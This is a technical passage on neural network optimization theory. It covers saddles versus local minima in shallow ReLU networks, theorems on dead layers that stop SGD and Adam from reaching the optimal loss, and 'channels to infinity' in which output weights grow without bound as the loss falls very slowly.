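Training that starts from tiny weights often pauses at a series of saddles. For networks with one hidden layer, one output, squared error and a ReLU-like activation, Wu and colleagues gave an exact test for whether training has paused at a saddle or a local minimum. They call a neuron an escape neuron if its output weight is zero and slightly rotating its input weights would allow a small output weight to lower the loss. A critical point is a local minimum if and only if it has no escape neurons. If it has an escape neuron, the loss can fall as quickly as it does near a strict saddle.

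In one experiment, 50 ReLU neurons were trained on five points, with starting weights of about 0.000005. Most neurons either died or lined up in two groups. The loss stayed level, dropped sharply after about 42,000 steps when a group grew, and dropped again after about 152,000. It then stayed level until the run stopped at 500,000 steps. A test showed that this last plateau is a local minimum, and small random changes to the weights never lowered the loss. One group of neurons had settled with its corner exactly on a training point, so an analysis limited to the smooth parts of the loss would have missed this minimum. The network had ten times as many neurons as examples, so it could have fitted the data exactly.

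### Dead layers under SGD and Adam

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The noise in the batches can push a run out of a shallow minimum, but it can't revive a layer that is dead on all possible inputs, because every batch gives a zero gradient for that layer and all earlier ones.

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, turned this into a theorem for fully connected networks of any depth and width. The activation must be constant on some interval but not everywhere, as the ReLU is. The inputs must be bounded, the weights must start from a normal distribution, and the average target must vary with the input. Under these conditions, with positive probability, the population loss stays at least a fixed amount above the lowest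 attainable loss throughout training. The theorem covers SGD with any step sizes and batch sizes, and a more general version covers Adam and other optimisers. Two 2024 papers by Jentzen and Riekert, *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* and *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, concern convergence of the weights to a global minimum. The 2025 result is stronger because it also rules out a loss that approaches its lowest value while the weights do not converge.

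A "positive probability" can be extremely small. At initialization, all n neurons of a ReLU layer are inactive on any given example with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the layer starts dead on all the data is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the layer's inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer, they are never negative, so the layer is dead whenever all its weights and biases are negative. When both layers have n neurons, this happens with probability 2^(−n(n+1)).

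A layer of two neurons therefore has between a 1/64 and a 1/4 chance of starting dead. In a stack of 100 such layers, the chance that at least one starts dead is at least 79%. For a single layer of 100 neurons, the chance is below 10⁻³⁰.

Do and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for activations that are constant below some value, the probability of failure tends to one as networks become very deep relative to their width. Neither theorem accounts for layers that die during training or for skip connections, which let the signal pass around a dead layer.

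### Minimum, saddle or endless descent

A flat loss curve can mean that training has reached a minimum, a saddle that it leaves very slowly, or a valley that never ends. Furman and colleagues found such saddles in networks for parity. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) tested which of the three outcomes occurs when small networks are trained.

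Martinelli and colleagues first trained networks with one to five hidden neurons, two inputs and no biases. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended at flat minima where two neurons had the same input weights, the kind that Fukumizu and Amari obtained by splitting a neuron. Adding biases removed almost all of these minima.

Networks with biases often entered what the paper calls channels to infinity. In a channel, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Two sigmoid neurons can show why this pays. For a small number ε, let the network compute

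[σ(x + ε) − σ(x − ε)]/(2ε).

As ε shrinks, this approaches the slope of the sigmoid, a bump that two sigmoid neurons cannot produce exactly with finite weights. With output weights of ±5, it is already within about 0.0002 of the bump, and with ±50, within about 0.000002.

If that bump is the target, the squared error falls as 1/A⁴, where A is the size of the output weights, and its slope falls as 1/A⁵. Gradient descent therefore takes about a million times as long to make the weights ten times larger. A researcher who stopped the run after any practical length of time would see a tiny gradient and no clear way to reduce the error, and would probably record a flat local minimum.

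Martinelli and colleagues trained fully connected softplus networks with up to three hidden layers on a polynomial-based target and on random smooth functions, from a standard random start. They counted a run as in a channel only if its last steps moved almost entirely along the channel. A substantial share of runs met this criterion on every data set, and the share was larger for rougher targets. Their losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. The paper also reports channels for sigmoid networks.

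For smooth activations, there may be no global minimum for training to reach. Ibragimov and colleagues cite proofs that for sigmoid, tanh and softplus networks, even some smooth targets have no best setting of the weights, so the loss can approach its lower limit only if the weights grow without bound. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps diverges in this way for polynomial targets. It also notes that the result fails for ReLU networks, which do have a global minimum, and that adding weight decay always restores one.

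The networks in these tests are small by current standards. The largest is Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues used 50 hidden neurons, and the channel that Martinelli and colleagues plot in most detail comes from a network with four. None of the experiments shows whether a modern language model, with billions of weights, ends its training at a minimum, near a saddle or in a channel.
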